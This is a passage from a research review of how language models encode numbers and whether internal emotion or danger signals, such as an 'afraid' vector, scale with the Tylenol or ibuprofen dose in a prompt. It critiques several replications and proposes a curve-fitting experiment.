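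They then divided each gap between neighbouring powers of ten by the gap before it. On a linear scale, the gap from 100 to 1,000 is ten times the gap from 10 to 100, so the ratio is 10. On a logarithmic scale the gaps are equal, so the ratio is 1. For a power law with exponent *p*, the ratio is 10ᵖ. A ratio below 1 means the gaps shrink as the numbers grow, as on a saturating curve.

| Model | Gap ratio with PCA | Gap ratio with PLS |
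|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1.33 | 1.93 |

With PCA, all five models come out near logarithmic or more compressed. With PLS, the curves straighten because PLS favors directions that track the raw number. Llama 2 7B goes from slight saturation to a power law with an exponent of about 0.42, and Mistral becomes roughly linear, though its ratio varied widely between runs. In a sixth model, Llama 3.1 8B, the PCA line did not keep the numbers in order. Fitting a danger probe with doses as the targets can straighten the curve in the same way. A danger direction built by subtracting averages over other texts avoids this problem.

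AlQuabeh and colleagues also tested strings of random letters with the same token lengths as the numbers. In Pythia, the letter strings had a gap ratio of 0.53, almost the same as the ratio for numbers, although the line captured only about half as much of the variation. Some of the apparent compression may therefore come from the length of the numeral.

### Digits, cycles and spelling

When Llama 3 8B adds numbers incorrectly, the result often has a single wrong digit. If the right answer is 833, the model is more likely to give 633 or 823 than 834. Levy and Geva took this as a sign that models store digits separately. They fitted probes that place each digit *t* on a circle:

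position of digit *t* = (cos(2π*t*/10), sin(2π*t*/10))

The probes read each base-10 digit as a position on a circle, where 9 lies next to 0. They recovered every digit of an unseen number 91 per cent of the time in Llama and 92 per cent in Mistral. Accuracy was 20 per cent or less with most other number bases, and less than 1 per cent when the probes treated the whole number as one position on a large circle.

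The digit code also affects what the model writes. Levy and Geva moved a digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change the digit by 5, turning 375 into 325, for example. Llama then gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases and came close in about half. They allow that the same activation may contain several redundant codes for a number.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) modelled the activation for a number from 0 to 99 as a helix, with a straight component that grows with the number and circular components that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they replaced a number's real activation in the model GPT-J with this approximation, it had about 86 per cent of the real activation's effect on the answer to an addition problem. A polynomial curve of similar complexity had 37 per cent.

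The straight component does not rule out logarithmic spacing, because linear and logarithmic scales are hard to tell apart over such a narrow range. Two-digit numbers have a correlation of about 0.96 with their logarithms. When Kantamneni and Tegmark extended the range to 360, the main component had a sharp break at 100.

Other researchers have found such cycles in many models. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that probes built from sine waves decode the input representations of numbers almost perfectly, except in OLMo 2 32B. But a visible cycle does not guarantee that the model can use it. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number appears in text. They trained a transformer, the design behind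 most current language models, and an LSTM, an older design, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger peak at 10, but unrelated variation swamped the pattern, and a linear probe could read a number's last digit only at chance. A linear probe on the transformer could read the last digit well.

When language models rate how similar two numbers are, the ratings also depend on how the numerals are written. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with logarithmic distance and with edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one numeral into the other. Logarithmic distance alone explained about 61 per cent of the variance in the ratings, edit distance alone about 21 per cent, and the two together 73 per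 cent. Replacing logarithmic distance with the plain difference lowered the combined figure to 57 per cent.

This mixture can cause errors with quantities that resemble doses. In one test, a model had to choose which of two test tubes, at 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to a compound's target concentration of 785. The first shares more digits with the target, but the second is much closer. On three-digit problems of this kind, Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube 37 per cent of the time, its 70-billion-parameter version 11 per cent and GPT-4o 0.02 per cent. A danger signal could be prone to the same error, because 7999 and 8000 mg are practically the same dose but have no digit in common, while 1000 and 8000 mg differ in only one digit.

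### How one activation can hold several codes

An activation has thousands of dimensions, so it can hold both a logarithmic scale and a set of digit circles. For example, a made-up code could have three coordinates, where the first is 10 ln *x* and the other two place the last digit of *x* on a circle of radius 1. Between 20 and 200, the first coordinate changes by 23 and the point on the circle stays the same. Between 199 and 200, the first coordinate changes by only 0.05, but the last digit goes from 9 to 0, which moves the point on the circle a straight-line distance of 0.62.

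Distances between widely spaced numbers in this code follow a logarithmic scale, a probe trained on last digits reveals a circle, and a linear probe fitted to ln *x* recovers it perfectly. All three results are correct. The remaining disagreements are about how much of the activation each code takes up and which one the model uses for a given task.

### Distances between 26 numbers

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) studied how language models encode the size of numbers using representational similarity analysis, a neuroscience method that compares the distances between a system's internal states with the distances a theory predicts. Cacioli placed 26 values from 1 to 1,000 in five neutral sentences, ran them through Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and averaged each number's activations across the sentences. This gave one point per number at each layer, and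 325 pairwise distances.

The theories predict different distances between numbers. On a linear scale, 500 and 700 are 200 times as far apart as 1 and 2. On a logarithmic scale, they are about half as far apart as 1 and 2, because 700 is 1.4 times 500 while 2 is twice 1. Cacioli measured the distances between activations, both as angles and as straight-line distances, and compared them with linear, logarithmic and power-law predictions.

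Logarithmic spacing fitted the measured distances better than linear spacing at all 16 of the layers chosen in advance, which make up the upper half of each model. At the best layers in Llama, the rank correlation with those distances was 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic prediction and 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear one. A logarithmic scale also fitted better than a linear one for durations from a second to a year and lengths from a metre to 1,000 km, though a power law fitted durations better at some layers. In a third model, Qwen 2.5 7B, logarithmic spacing again fitted numbers better than linear spacing, but the fit was looser.

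The fitted Stevens exponent was about 0.01 in all three models, which makes the curve practically logarithmic. Cacioli describes this as stronger compression than in any human sense, but the human exponents come from people's ratings and this one comes from distances between activations, so they are not directly comparable. The value may also be the same in all three models because the fitting procedure reached the lowest exponent it allowed.

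A number's digit count rises with its logarithm, so digit count could produce a similar pattern. When Cacioli separated the two statistically, log-magnitude explained 55 to 63 per cent of the variance in distances, and digit count explained 8 to 15 per cent. Nouns matched to the numbers for frequency showed no comparable ordering, so word frequency alone is unlikely to explain the pattern.

This evidence has two limits when applied to danger signals. Cacioli acknowledges that rank correlations cannot distinguish a logarithm from other smooth, compressed curves. The distances also use the whole activation, whereas a danger signal is a projection onto a single direction, so two doses can be far apart in the whole space and still have the same projection.

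### Do number frequencies explain the compression?

Efficient coding theory predicts a logarithmic code when the frequency of a number *x* is proportional to 1/*x*. Cacioli checked this condition by counting about six million occurrences of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in half a million web documents. Their frequency fell roughly as 1/*x*^0.77, more slowly than the theory's 1/*x*.

Cacioli considers a decline in number frequency of 1/*x*^0.77 close enough to 1/*x* to produce an approximately logarithmic code. In the information-maximising version of the theory, however, this decline produces a power law with an exponent of about 0.23. Half of the range would then go to numbers up to about 109, compared with 32 for a true logarithm. The models appear to compress numbers more than the frequencies alone would predict. Testing whether the frequencies cause the compression would require training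 models on texts with different number frequencies, which Cacioli did not do.

### Digit boundaries and units

A follow-up, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026), looked for sudden jumps in the spacing. Across six models, the logarithmic prediction fitted the distances better when it added a fixed amount for pairs on opposite sides of 10. The improvement was larger at 100 and very small around 150, a control value where the number of digits does not change. Llama showed the jump at 10 even though it stores both 9 and 10 as single tokens, so a change in the number of tokens cannot fully explain the jump.

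An effect of digit count can be mistaken for a danger threshold. If a danger signal jumps between 9,500 and 10,500 mg, the cause may be the extra digit. To test this, a researcher could describe the same doses as 19 and 21 tablets of 500 mg, which keeps the number of digits the same. A jump that appears in both versions is more likely to reflect the dose.

Cacioli found no jump around 22°C, the assumed boundary between cold and hot. This suggests that a familiar category does not automatically distort the number scale itself. The result is weak evidence about danger thresholds, because "hot" has no sharp boundary and a later layer could still apply a threshold.

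Units cause another problem, because in Cacioli's first study equal quantities in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, had less similar activations than different quantities in the same unit. A logarithmic code should make conversion easy, since multiplying by 1,000 only adds a constant (ln 8,000 = ln 8 + ln 1,000), but the models had apparently not made that adjustment at the point where Cacioli measured their activations. A danger signal that tracks the dose should be similar for 8 g and 8,000 mg, while one that mostly follows the numeral would be much lower for 8 g.

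### Do models use the logarithmic spacing?

If models compare quantities on a noisy logarithmic scale, their accuracy should depend on the ratio between the quantities, as Weber's law describes. Cacioli tested this with questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. Llama was right 79 per cent of the time overall. Its accuracy was 75 per cent when the larger quantity was 5 per cent greater than the smaller, and rose to 89 per cent when it was three times as large. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, within the range Cacioli gives for people, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36.

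Mistral was right almost as often, at 75 per cent, but the absolute difference between the quantities predicted its accuracy better than their ratio did. Its Weber fraction was 0.53. Qwen behaved more like Llama, with a Weber fraction of 0.18 and an even wider interval. The three models therefore behaved differently despite similar internal spacing.

Mistral's results are also hard to interpret. The model scored only 50 per cent on a control task with plain digits, which Cacioli attributes to a failure to use its number representations. But both Llama and Mistral compared plain digits almost perfectly in the later intervention experiment, so the low score may reflect the format of the question.

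On durations and lengths, Llama and Mistral performed at chance despite their logarithmic spacing. Unit conversion is the likely confound, because the questions mixed units and could ask a model to compare a year with 200 days. Cacioli had planned to switch to a single unit if the models represented the same quantity differently in different units. They did, but Cacioli did not run the single-unit version. The models may therefore have failed at converting units, comparing sizes, or both.

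Cacioli then used a linear probe to find a direction for log-magnitude, pushed the activations along it during 200 comparisons, and measured how far the probability of each answer moved. Pushes in ten random directions served as a baseline. At layer 5 of Llama, pushes along the magnitude direction caused an average shift of 0.028, about four times the 0.007 from random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, they had only 1.2 times the effect of random pushes.

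The paper's table lists that late effect as a shift of 0.001, but its text gives 0.011, compared with 0.009 for random directions. The figures in the text match the stated ratio of 1.22, so the table is probably wrong. If so, the late push moved the answers, but hardly more than a random push of the same size.

The contrast between layers is less clear in Mistral, where pushing along the magnitude direction had 2.9 times the effect of pushing along a random direction at an early layer and 2.3 times at a late one. Cacioli points out that with 4,096 dimensions and only 26 numbers, a probe can fit the data perfectly in many ways, so the direction it finds may not be the one the model uses. Late layers might also use magnitude in a nonlinear way that pushing along one direction would not reveal.

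Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap between what a model stores and what it uses. Their probes could read a number's value at every later token in the question, but replacing the activations at most of those tokens barely changed the answer. One exception was the last token, where the model seemed to hold its result. Pushing Mistral's last-token activations towards larger numbers, in the layers where it calculates, raised its answer in up to 73 per cent of cases.

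### Accurate probes, wrong answers

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) measured the gap between probes' predictions and models' own answers. They asked models which of two numbers is larger when one is in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. They also fitted linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number from the activations at its last token.

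In Mistral 7B, the probe's median error was 2.3 per cent on these artificial questions and 19 per cent on numbers in scientific papers. An error of 19 per cent would put the estimate for 8,000 mg at about 6,700 or 9,500 mg. That is accurate enough to tell a normal dose from a massive one, but poor for locating a threshold. Probes trained only on decimals did much worse on scientific notation, and vice versa.

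A second kind of probe, trained to pick the larger number from a model's activations at the end of the question, was right 94 to 99 per cent of the time across seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The same models were right only 50 to 70 per cent of the time when they answered in words. GPT-4.1, a larger model whose activations could not be probed, answered correctly 94 per cent of the time.

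The comparison favours the probes because they learned from 8,000 labelled examples, while the models saw one worked example before answering. Some models copied the position of the correct answer in that example, and more examples helped. Even so, the models' activations contained information that their answers did not reflect. Training on the task raised average accuracy from 57 to 92 per cent, and adding the probe's error to the training objective raised it to 95 per cent. This suggests that a clearer internal comparison helps the model answer. However, Yuchi and colleagues did not test how the model uses that comparison while it answers.

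### From a logarithmic number to a danger signal

To produce a danger signal, the model has to combine the number with its unit, the substance and what it has learned about safe amounts, and each layer can change how the signal scales with the number. Suppose an early layer represents the dose *x* as ln *x*. If later layers only rescale this value and add it to the danger direction, the signal will be logarithmic in the dose. If they exponentiate it instead, the signal follows a power law, because e^(*p* ln *x*) = *x*ᵖ. With *p* equal to 1, the signal is linear in the dose even though the early layer represented the dose logarithmically.

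A third possibility is that later layers compare the dose with a remembered limit *K* and produce a soft yes-or-no judgement. A logistic function of the difference between the logarithms does this, and it is exactly the Hill curve:

1 / (1 + e^(−*n*(ln *x* − ln *K*))) = *x*ⁿ / (*x*ⁿ + *K*ⁿ)

A logarithmic number code is therefore compatible with all the main candidate curves. It makes a logarithmic danger signal likely only if the later layers pass the number on unchanged.

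There is some reason to expect a judgement instead. In four of the seven open models that Yuchi and colleagues tested, the probe that predicts which number is larger was much more reliable on close pairs than comparing the two estimated sizes. They infer that these models compute the comparison internally. Judging a dose is harder, because the prompt usually contains only one of the two numbers and the model has to recall the limit. Models may encode recalled quantities in a less orderly way than written ones. When AlQuabeh and colleagues asked two Llama models for the populations of cities and countries, the rank correlation between the true figures and positions on the best-fitting line was only about 0.6.

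Plotting the danger signal against the logarithm of the dose would help distinguish these possibilities. If the later layers pass the number on unchanged, the points should lie on a straight line. They would curve upwards for a power law with a positive exponent and form an S-shaped curve for a threshold judgement. The doses would again need to extend well above and below the suspected threshold.

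## Experiments that change one number in a prompt

Three teams have varied the dose in an otherwise fixed message and measured how signals inside a language model responded. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three smaller open models, and each team found signals that rose with the dose. These experiments are the most direct evidence on how a danger signal scales, but none of the teams fitted a curve to its measurements.

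### From stories to a Tylenol prompt

Anthropic started from 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding". Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short stories in which characters experience each one, and the researchers fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, sets out the recipe in detail. The model writes 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 in all, and avoids naming the emotion. The researchers average each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Then:

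"afraid" vector = average activation (afraid stories) − average activation (stories for all 171 emotions)

Finally, the researchers remove patterns unrelated to emotion. They run emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, find the main directions in which the activations vary, and keep enough of them to explain half of the variance. They then subtract these directions from every emotion vector.

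The comparison text is therefore the average emotional story, rather than a calm or neutral one. Every emotion has the same number of stories, so the 171 vectors add up to zero, and so do their dot products with any activation before rescaling. If the "afraid" reading rises, some other readings have to fall. With so many vectors, the "calm" reading doesn't have to fall, but a rise in "afraid" and a fall in "calm" are not fully independent findings.

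Scherbakov and colleagues reuse Anthropic's Tylenol prompt and print its wording. The user feels great, has just taken a certain number of milligrams, is pain-free and asks for help getting more. The message is equally cheerful at every dose, so frightened words cannot explain why "afraid" rises with the dose while "calm" falls. The change has to depend on something the model has learned about Tylenol, or at least about large numbers of milligrams.

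The "afraid" reading comes from just before Claude's reply, so it may reflect the alarmed tone of the coming answer rather than an estimate of the danger. Anthropic found that emotion vectors mostly encode the emotional content relevant to the model's current or upcoming output. A signal of tone would also rise with the dose, but it could follow a different curve from an estimate of the danger. The tone might change abruptly, from casual advice at one dose to an urgent warning at the next, even if the model represented the danger as growing smoothly.

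### Six templates in Llama

In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Hong generated a new set of 205,200 stories, built all 171 vectors at layer 21 of 32, and inserted numbers into six sentence templates. One template varies the amount of Tylenol the user has taken for back pain, from 500 to 8,000 mg, and another varies the hours that someone has gone without food or drink. For each template, Hong read four vectors ("afraid", "happy", "sad" and "calm") at the last token of the prompt, which gave 24 trends.

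Hong predicted whether each trend would rise or fall, then calculated the rank correlation between the numbers and the readings. The trend had the expected sign in 19 of the 24 cases, and the correlation was above 0.7 or below −0.7 in 20. The cases are not independent, because a number that raises "afraid" will usually lower "happy" and "calm" as well, so the evidence is closer to six trials than to 24. Getting 19 or more signs right by chance is therefore more likely than the figure of about 0.3 per cent for 24 independent coin flips.

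At least one strong trend had the opposite sign from the one expected, since five trends lacked the expected sign and only four fell short of 0.7. Hong doesn't break the totals down by template, so we can't tell which trend it was. It was not "afraid" in the Tylenol or food template, because both rose as they did in Claude. If it was "happy" in an ambiguous template, the flaw would be minor, but a strong fall in "afraid" as the danger grew would be direct evidence against treating the vector as a danger signal.

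Hong picked Llama 3.1 8B because it did best in a smaller trial run of several open models, meeting 7 of 11 criteria for reproducing Anthropic's findings. Other small models might therefore respond less clearly.

### Cosine similarities above 1

The vertical axis in Hong's plots of the 24 trends is labelled "cosine similarity" and runs from about −1.5 to 2.0, while Anthropic's corresponding readings run from about −0.08 to 0.08. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so Hong's label must be wrong. In *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, a blog post about the same work, Hong attributes the wider range to emotion vectors that project more strongly onto Llama's activations. That would explain larger projections but not larger cosines, because a cosine divides out the length of the activation.

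The readings are most likely projections. In a later experiment on the model's preferences, Hong describes projecting activations onto the emotion vectors, gets values of up to 1.75, and treats the gap between these and Anthropic's values as the same difference in scale. The size of the readings is also plausible for projections, since a projection of 2.0 from an activation of length 39.6 (the average in the Llama model mentioned earlier) corresponds to a cosine of about 0.05, which is within Anthropic's range.

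They could also be z-scores, which give each reading's distance from the mean in standard deviations. A range from −1.5 to 2.0 would be typical of z-scores, and Hong's revision notes mention changing another figure's label from "z-score" to "cosine similarity".

If Hong calculated the rank correlations from the plotted readings, they are valid either way, though they describe projections or z-scores rather than cosines. The uncertainty matters more for curves. Converting projections to z-scores only shifts and stretches a curve, so a straight line stays straight. But it can make a tiny trend look as large as a strong one. Converting projections to cosines can bend the curve if the length of the activation changes with the dose. Cosines can't exceed 1, but Anthropic's own readings are so far below 1 that this limit would barely distort them.

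### Ibuprofen, cough syrup and steps

Scherbakov and colleagues ran a newer version of the test on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b. They used the cosine at the last token before the reply and added two drugs and a control in which the user reports how many steps they walked.

| Prompt | Amounts | Values | Doublings covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tylenol | 1,000–9,000 mg | 9, evenly spaced | 3.2 |
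| Cough syrup | 100–900 ml | 9, evenly spaced | 3.2 |
| Ibuprofen | 100–19,200 mg | 14, unevenly spaced | 7.6 |
| Steps walked | 1,000–9,000 | 9, evenly spaced | 3.2 |

The control uses the same nine numbers as the Tylenol prompt and nearly the same sentence, including the good mood and the request for help with more. In all three models, the selected vectors responded more strongly as the drug doses rose, while their response to the step count stayed near zero. The rise with Tylenol is therefore not a general response to larger numbers.

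However, Scherbakov and colleagues chose these vectors because they behave this way. They scored each of their 1,036 concept vectors by averaging its change from the lowest to the highest amount across the three drugs, then subtracting its change for steps. They plotted the two highest-scoring vectors for each model beside a single random direction. Even if all 1,036 scores were independent, normally distributed noise, the highest would typically be about three standard deviations above the average. A fairer test would compare the chosen vectors with the best of 1,036 random directions, or choose the vectors using one drug and test them on another.

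The ibuprofen series is the most useful for studying the shape of the curve. It covers a 192-fold range of doses, and its prompt mentions only the dose and back pain. The user doesn't ask for more of the drug, so such a request can't explain the rise. The doses go from three to four digits at 1,000 mg and from four to five at 10,000 mg, and the model's representation of the number itself may jump at those points.

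The Tylenol series avoids this problem because all its doses have four digits, but its range is too narrow to distinguish the main curves. Five of the nine doses lie between 5,000 and 9,000 mg, which is less than one doubling. Across the series, the dose and its logarithm have a correlation of 0.95, so a signal that follows the dose will look much like one that follows its logarithm.

### High correlations that fit every curve

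As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a curve to a danger signal across doses. Correlations can't substitute for a fitted curve. The table below shows how strongly five noiseless signals correlate with the six doses used earlier, from 500 to 16,000 mg. The Pearson correlation, unlike the rank correlation, measures how close the points lie to a straight line.

| Signal | Rank correlation with dose | Pearson correlation with dose | Pearson correlation with log dose |
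|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Square root | 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Hill, half-point 10,000 mg | 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Hill, half-point 1,000 mg | 1 | 0.59 | 0.86 |

The rank correlation is again 1 in every row. The Pearson correlation is more informative, but it can still be misleading. The square-root signal and the first Hill signal both have a correlation of 0.98 with the dose, although the square-root signal rises fastest at low doses and the Hill signal barely moves until 4,000 mg. A researcher who saw only that correlation might call either signal linear.

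Hong's cut-off of 0.7 is looser still. Suppose a signal rises from 500 to 4,000 mg, then falls at 8,000 and again at 16,000 mg, but stays above its value at 2,000 mg. Its rank correlation with dose is 0.77, so it would count as a strong rising trend even though it falls over the most dangerous part of the range. With only six doses, noise alone would also give a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7 about one time in seven.

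### Is "afraid" a danger signal?

A person's fear can be out of proportion to the danger they are in. Someone might panic after a normal dose or cheerfully report a massive overdose. The Tylenol prompt uses only a cheerful tone. A fuller test would include both cheerful and frightened messages, each with a range of doses. A danger signal should depend mainly on the dose, and a fear signal mainly on the tone.

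Replications in Google's Gemma models help to show what the "afraid" vector represents, although none of them varied a number in a prompt. Hollowell rebuilt all 171 vectors in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained as an assistant. The "afraid" vector had a cosine of 0.987 with "scared" and 0.933 with "terrified". *Gemotions*, a replication in Gemma 4 31B, found a cosine of 0.974 between "afraid" and "scared". The recipe therefore finds a consistent region for fear in different models, but readings from "afraid" and "scared" are practically the same measurement, so they do not corroborate each other.

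Much of what these vectors share with those for other emotions is valence, how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is. In Hollowell's base model, the direction along which the 171 vectors vary most runs from "optimistic" and "kind" at one end to "terrified", "hysterical" and "frightened" at the other. Positions along it correlate at 0.72 with human ratings of pleasantness. Fear is at the unpleasant extreme, so almost any bad news could raise the "afraid" reading.

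Fear differs from sadness mainly in arousal, or how agitated the emotion is, and the models represent arousal less consistently than valence. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) compared six Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Across the six, the main direction's correlation with human ratings of valence was between 0.71 and 0.78, while the second direction's correlation with arousal ranged from 0.36 to 0.67. In the Gemma 4 model, the second direction separated hostile emotions from tranquil ones and did not clearly match arousal. A rising "afraid" reading is therefore weaker evidence that a message is getting more alarming than that it is getting worse.

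In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) found a similar overlap in two small Qwen models. They built directions for eight emotions, including fear, from labelled online comments. A classifier given only a tweet's projections on these directions told positive from negative tweets with 89 to 91 per cent accuracy. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results do not establish a mechanism specific to emotion.

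Researchers could partly correct for this overlap by removing valence from the fear vector. If *v* is the "afraid" vector and *u* is a valence direction of length 1, the remainder is:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v·u*)*u*

If the reading along *v*′ still rises with the dose, general unpleasantness along *u* cannot explain the whole effect. If only the reading along *u* rises, the "afraid" vector is responding to bad news in general. Comparing "afraid" with "sad" over the same doses would be a simpler check. Hong measured both but reported only whether each trend was strong and had the expected sign.

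### Where the strongest activations fall

Another way to check a vector is to look at the text that activates it most. Hollowell ran the base Gemma model on 47,274 documents and found the token with the highest reading for each of the 171 vectors. In 52.6 per cent of cases, it was a number, a punctuation mark or other symbol, a blank space, or a function word such as "the". In the 148 top-ranked documents that contained the vector's own emotion word, the highest reading fell on that word only nine times.

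This is partly a property of extreme readings in general, since random directions peaked on such uninformative tokens even more often, 66 per cent of the time. The vectors' peaks usually fell in passages that fitted the emotion, but in the wrong place within them. Language models may collect information about a passage at punctuation marks and names, so a peak on a comma is not necessarily an error.

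The fear vectors were especially hard to tell apart. Hollowell took the 20 highest-scoring passages for each of 16 fear words, and the 320 results had only 72 distinct peaks. The vectors for "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their top 20 passages. Hollowell describes the group as a single "racing-heart detector" because its strongest activations often fell on bodily symptoms. Such a vector could rise when a message describes symptoms, whatever the dose.

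These results are a reason not to read the signal at the dose itself. Bare numerals were the most common type of peak, at 21 per cent, often because the digit belonged to a placeholder such as "NAME_1" that had replaced a person's name. The results do not directly undermine the Tylenol readings, because all three teams took their readings at the end of the prompt rather than searching for a peak.

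Hollowell gave the base model 12 short scenarios, each implying a particular emotion, and took readings at the last token of the user's message. The vector for the implied emotion never had the highest reading, because each vector had its own large offset. When Hollowell subtracted each vector's average reading, the implied emotion ranked in the top 15 for all 12 scenarios. Hollowell chose this correction after the strict test had failed and does not count it as a result. In Hong's Llama model, the right vector came first in 9 of 12 scenarios without such a correction.

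A constant offset raises or lowers a dose curve without changing its shape, but it makes comparisons between vectors unreliable. For instance, if "afraid" overtakes "calm" at 6,000 mg, the crossing point may depend on the two offsets and need not mark a threshold for danger.

### Emotions or situations

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) proposes that a model may represent situations rather than emotions. People describe situations in emotional language, so vectors built from emotional stories would pick up part of the model's representation of the situation. On this account, the "afraid" reading on the Tylenol prompt rises because the prompt increasingly resembles a medical emergency, and "afraid" is the closest match among the 171 human labels.

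This would partly help with measuring danger, since the aim is to track the situation rather than anyone's feelings. But an emotion vector would capture only the part of the situation that people usually describe with fear, and any aspect of the danger orthogonal to all 171 vectors would go undetected. The "afraid" reading could level off because more milligrams do not make a scene more frightening, while the model kept representing the growing risk along another direction.

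Peiris also points to results for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. Emotion readings for tasks the model preferred correlated at 0.35 to 0.43 with arousal, but only −0.14 to 0.22 with valence. Anthropic interpreted this as heightened engagement. Some of the rise with dose could therefore reflect how intense the message is. Prompts about larger lottery wins would test this, because the message becomes more intense as the number grows but no more dangerous.

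Researchers can also build a danger direction without starting from emotions. The LessWrong post *does gpt 2 have a fear direction* describes 40 pairs of dangerous and safe situations written without emotional words, such as standing at the edge of a rooftop and at the edge of a meadow. Subtracting the average activation for the safe situations from the average for the dangerous ones gives the direction. If it produced the same curve as "afraid", the curve would be less likely to come from how people write about fear.

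### An experiment that could identify the curve

The experimenter should choose the direction, layer and token before seeing any dose readings, to avoid the selection problem in the test by Scherbakov and colleagues. The experimenter can check the direction in advance on *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), a set of 480 texts that evoke emotions without naming them, with matched neutral texts and a range of intensities. A direction that can't separate mild from intense fear in these texts is unlikely to measure degrees of danger.

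The doses should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale around the suspected threshold. If the threshold were 10,000 mg, for example, 15 doses could run from 625 to 80,000 mg, each about 1.4 times the last, with eight below the threshold, one at it and six above. The largest dose has to be believable, because a model may treat an impossible dose as a typo or a joke, and the signal could then fall for reasons unrelated to danger.

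Each dose should appear in many different carrier sentences. If rewording moves the signal by a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging over 25 independent sentences reduces the random error to 0.02. Some sentences should be cheerful, some should be frightened, and some should leave out the request for more of the drug. The person in danger should stay the same across sentences or be varied deliberately. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), painful sentences averaged 0.84 along a pain direction in the first person and −0.07 in the third.

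The sentences will differ in how high their readings start and how strongly they respond. A suitable model for sentence *i* at dose *x* is:

*s*ᵢ(*x*) = *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ *f*(*x*) + error

Here *a*ᵢ is the sentence's baseline, *b*ᵢ is the size of its response, and *f* is the shared curve. The experimenter fits the model once for each candidate curve, leaving out some of each sentence's doses, and compares how well the fitted curves predict the readings at those doses. This test is fair to both simple and flexible curves. A Hill curve has two more adjustable numbers than a straight line, so it will nearly always fit the included doses better, but it will predict the omitted doses better only if the extra flexibility captures a real feature of the response.

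Holding out the highest and lowest doses distinguishes a logarithmic curve from a straight line far better than holding out one in the middle. Suppose the true signal is logarithmic, with values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 at 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 mg. The best straight line through these points is within 0.05 of all three. But at 16,000 mg it predicts 1.33 when the true value is 1.0, and at 500 mg it predicts 0.33 when the true value is 0.

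The same numbers should also appear in harmless sentences. The step count is a useful control, but 9,000 steps is an ordinary walk, while 9,000 mg is an unusual amount of Tylenol. A signal that responds to surprising quantities rather than danger would therefore pass this control. Adding an unusual but harmless quantity, such as the number of beads in a jar, would help rule that out. If the signal changes in the harmless sentences, the experimenter can subtract that change at each number before fitting the curves.

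Templates in which a larger number means less danger, such as a diver reporting *x* minutes of air left, provide a stronger control. Suppose the signal rises by 0.05 as the Tylenol dose grows and falls by 0.01 as the diver's air supply grows over a matching range. If the change in danger has equal and opposite effects in the two templates, and the larger number itself adds the same amount to both, then danger accounts for 0.03 of the Tylenol rise and the number for 0.02. With the Tylenol template alone, the full 0.05 could be mistaken for a response to danger.

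Finally, the experimenter can change the drug. If a second drug is dangerous only at four times the dose, a threshold curve should keep its shape and move two doublings to the right. A signal that follows only the numeral would not move. If the signal is purely logarithmic, a shift to the right looks the same as a lower baseline, because ln(*x*/4) equals ln *x* − ln 4. Comparing two drugs can therefore reveal a threshold only if the curve has a bend that the experimenter can locate.

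Results from different laboratories may still disagree if the laboratories build their directions differently. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) uses third-person descriptions of emotions because role-play and first-person writing can shift the extracted direction. Running all the doses with several independently built directions would show whether the shape of the curve depends on how the direction is built.

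## Harm probes and whether they measure degree

Researchers have done far more work on sorting texts into harmful and harmless than on varying the size of a harm. They usually sort texts with probes, and the best probes make few mistakes. But nearly all probes are trained on just two labels, so a text about a stolen stapler and a text about nerve gas can count equally as "harmful". High accuracy at this task therefore doesn't show how the danger signal changes with the size of the harm, or whether it changes at all.

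### How a harm probe learns

A researcher runs labelled texts through a model and records an activation *h* for each, often at the last token of a chosen layer. The logistic function then converts the probe's raw score, *w·h* + *b*, into a probability that the text is harmful:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w·h* + *b*)))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* to reduce a penalty, which is −ln *p* for a harmful text and −ln(1 − *p*) for a harmless one. The penalty for a harmful text is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.02 when *p* is 0.98. A harmful text's influence on the weights is proportional to 1 − *p*, so the first text has about 25 times as much influence as the second.

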